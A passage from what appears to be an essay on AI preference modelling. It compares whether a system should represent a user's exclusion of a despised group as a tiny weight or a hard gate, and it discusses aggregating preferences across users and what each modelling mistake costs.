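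The difference is clearer in cases of harm. Suppose dumping waste near the group's homes saves Nadia 10 cents and does $10,000 of damage to one home. The system refuses if it uses the small weight, because the damage then counts as 21 cents, but it dumps the waste if it uses the gate, because the damage counts as nothing. If dumping saved Nadia $1, the system would do it under either representation. A system that serves Tomas shouldn't use Nadia's weight for him when deciding how to treat him. It can store her exclusion to predict her choices and use a different standard for its own choices.

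That standard has to combine what many users want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that training AI systems on human feedback leaves open how to combine people's preferences. If a system adds up how much each user values each outcome, Nadia's zero for Tomas does limited harm, because his own valuation is still in the sum. But a gate on the whole sum would apply her exclusion to every user, removing his valuation and those of everyone who cares about him.

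The usual comparison data also don't show how much the excluded group stands to lose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that identical comparisons can come from populations with fundamentally different preferences in terms of welfare. Suppose 60 users slightly prefer policy A to policy B, and 40 others, all from the excluded group, would lose their homes under A. The comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, as they would if the 40 only slightly preferred B. To protect the minority, the system would have to learn how large their losses are, and a gate would discard that information.

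### What each mistake costs

The small weight suits people whose concern fades gradually, as the graded ratings of despised groups suggest it often does. It is easy to estimate and can always be corrected. But if Nadia's exclusion is really a rule, the system wastes $1 of her money on a $1 million benefit that means nothing to her. If such offers kept coming, it would spend all her savings.

A gate would be right for someone whose exclusion is a rule. In the kidney interviews, some people used rules that ignored information altogether, though few of those rules removed a person entirely. A gate is also easier to inspect than a weight. An auditor who finds the rule "exclude whoever poisoned the reservoir" can check whether the excluded person did so, but a weight of 0.00002 gives the auditor nothing to check.

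A mistaken gate can do far more harm than a mistaken small weight. If Nadia gives the group member a small weight, refusing the $1 million offer deprives her of something she would have valued at $21 and the group member of $1 million. Both losses grow without limit as the stakes rise. If the gate also sets a prior of zero on every positive weight, her later choices can't correct the mistake.

Keeping the system uncertain avoids committing it to either mistake, and I would make that the default for predicting what someone like Nadia will choose. The designer has to pick starting probabilities, and improving on them takes rare, high-stakes questions. The system will also be biased toward spending Nadia's money. Even if it is 99 percent sure of the gate, the remaining 1 percent sets a price of about $4.7 million, so it will always spend if the benefit is large enough. A spending limit that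 Nadia sets herself, or a rule that the system must ask her before any unusual gift, would limit the effect of this bias without forcing the system to settle on one view.
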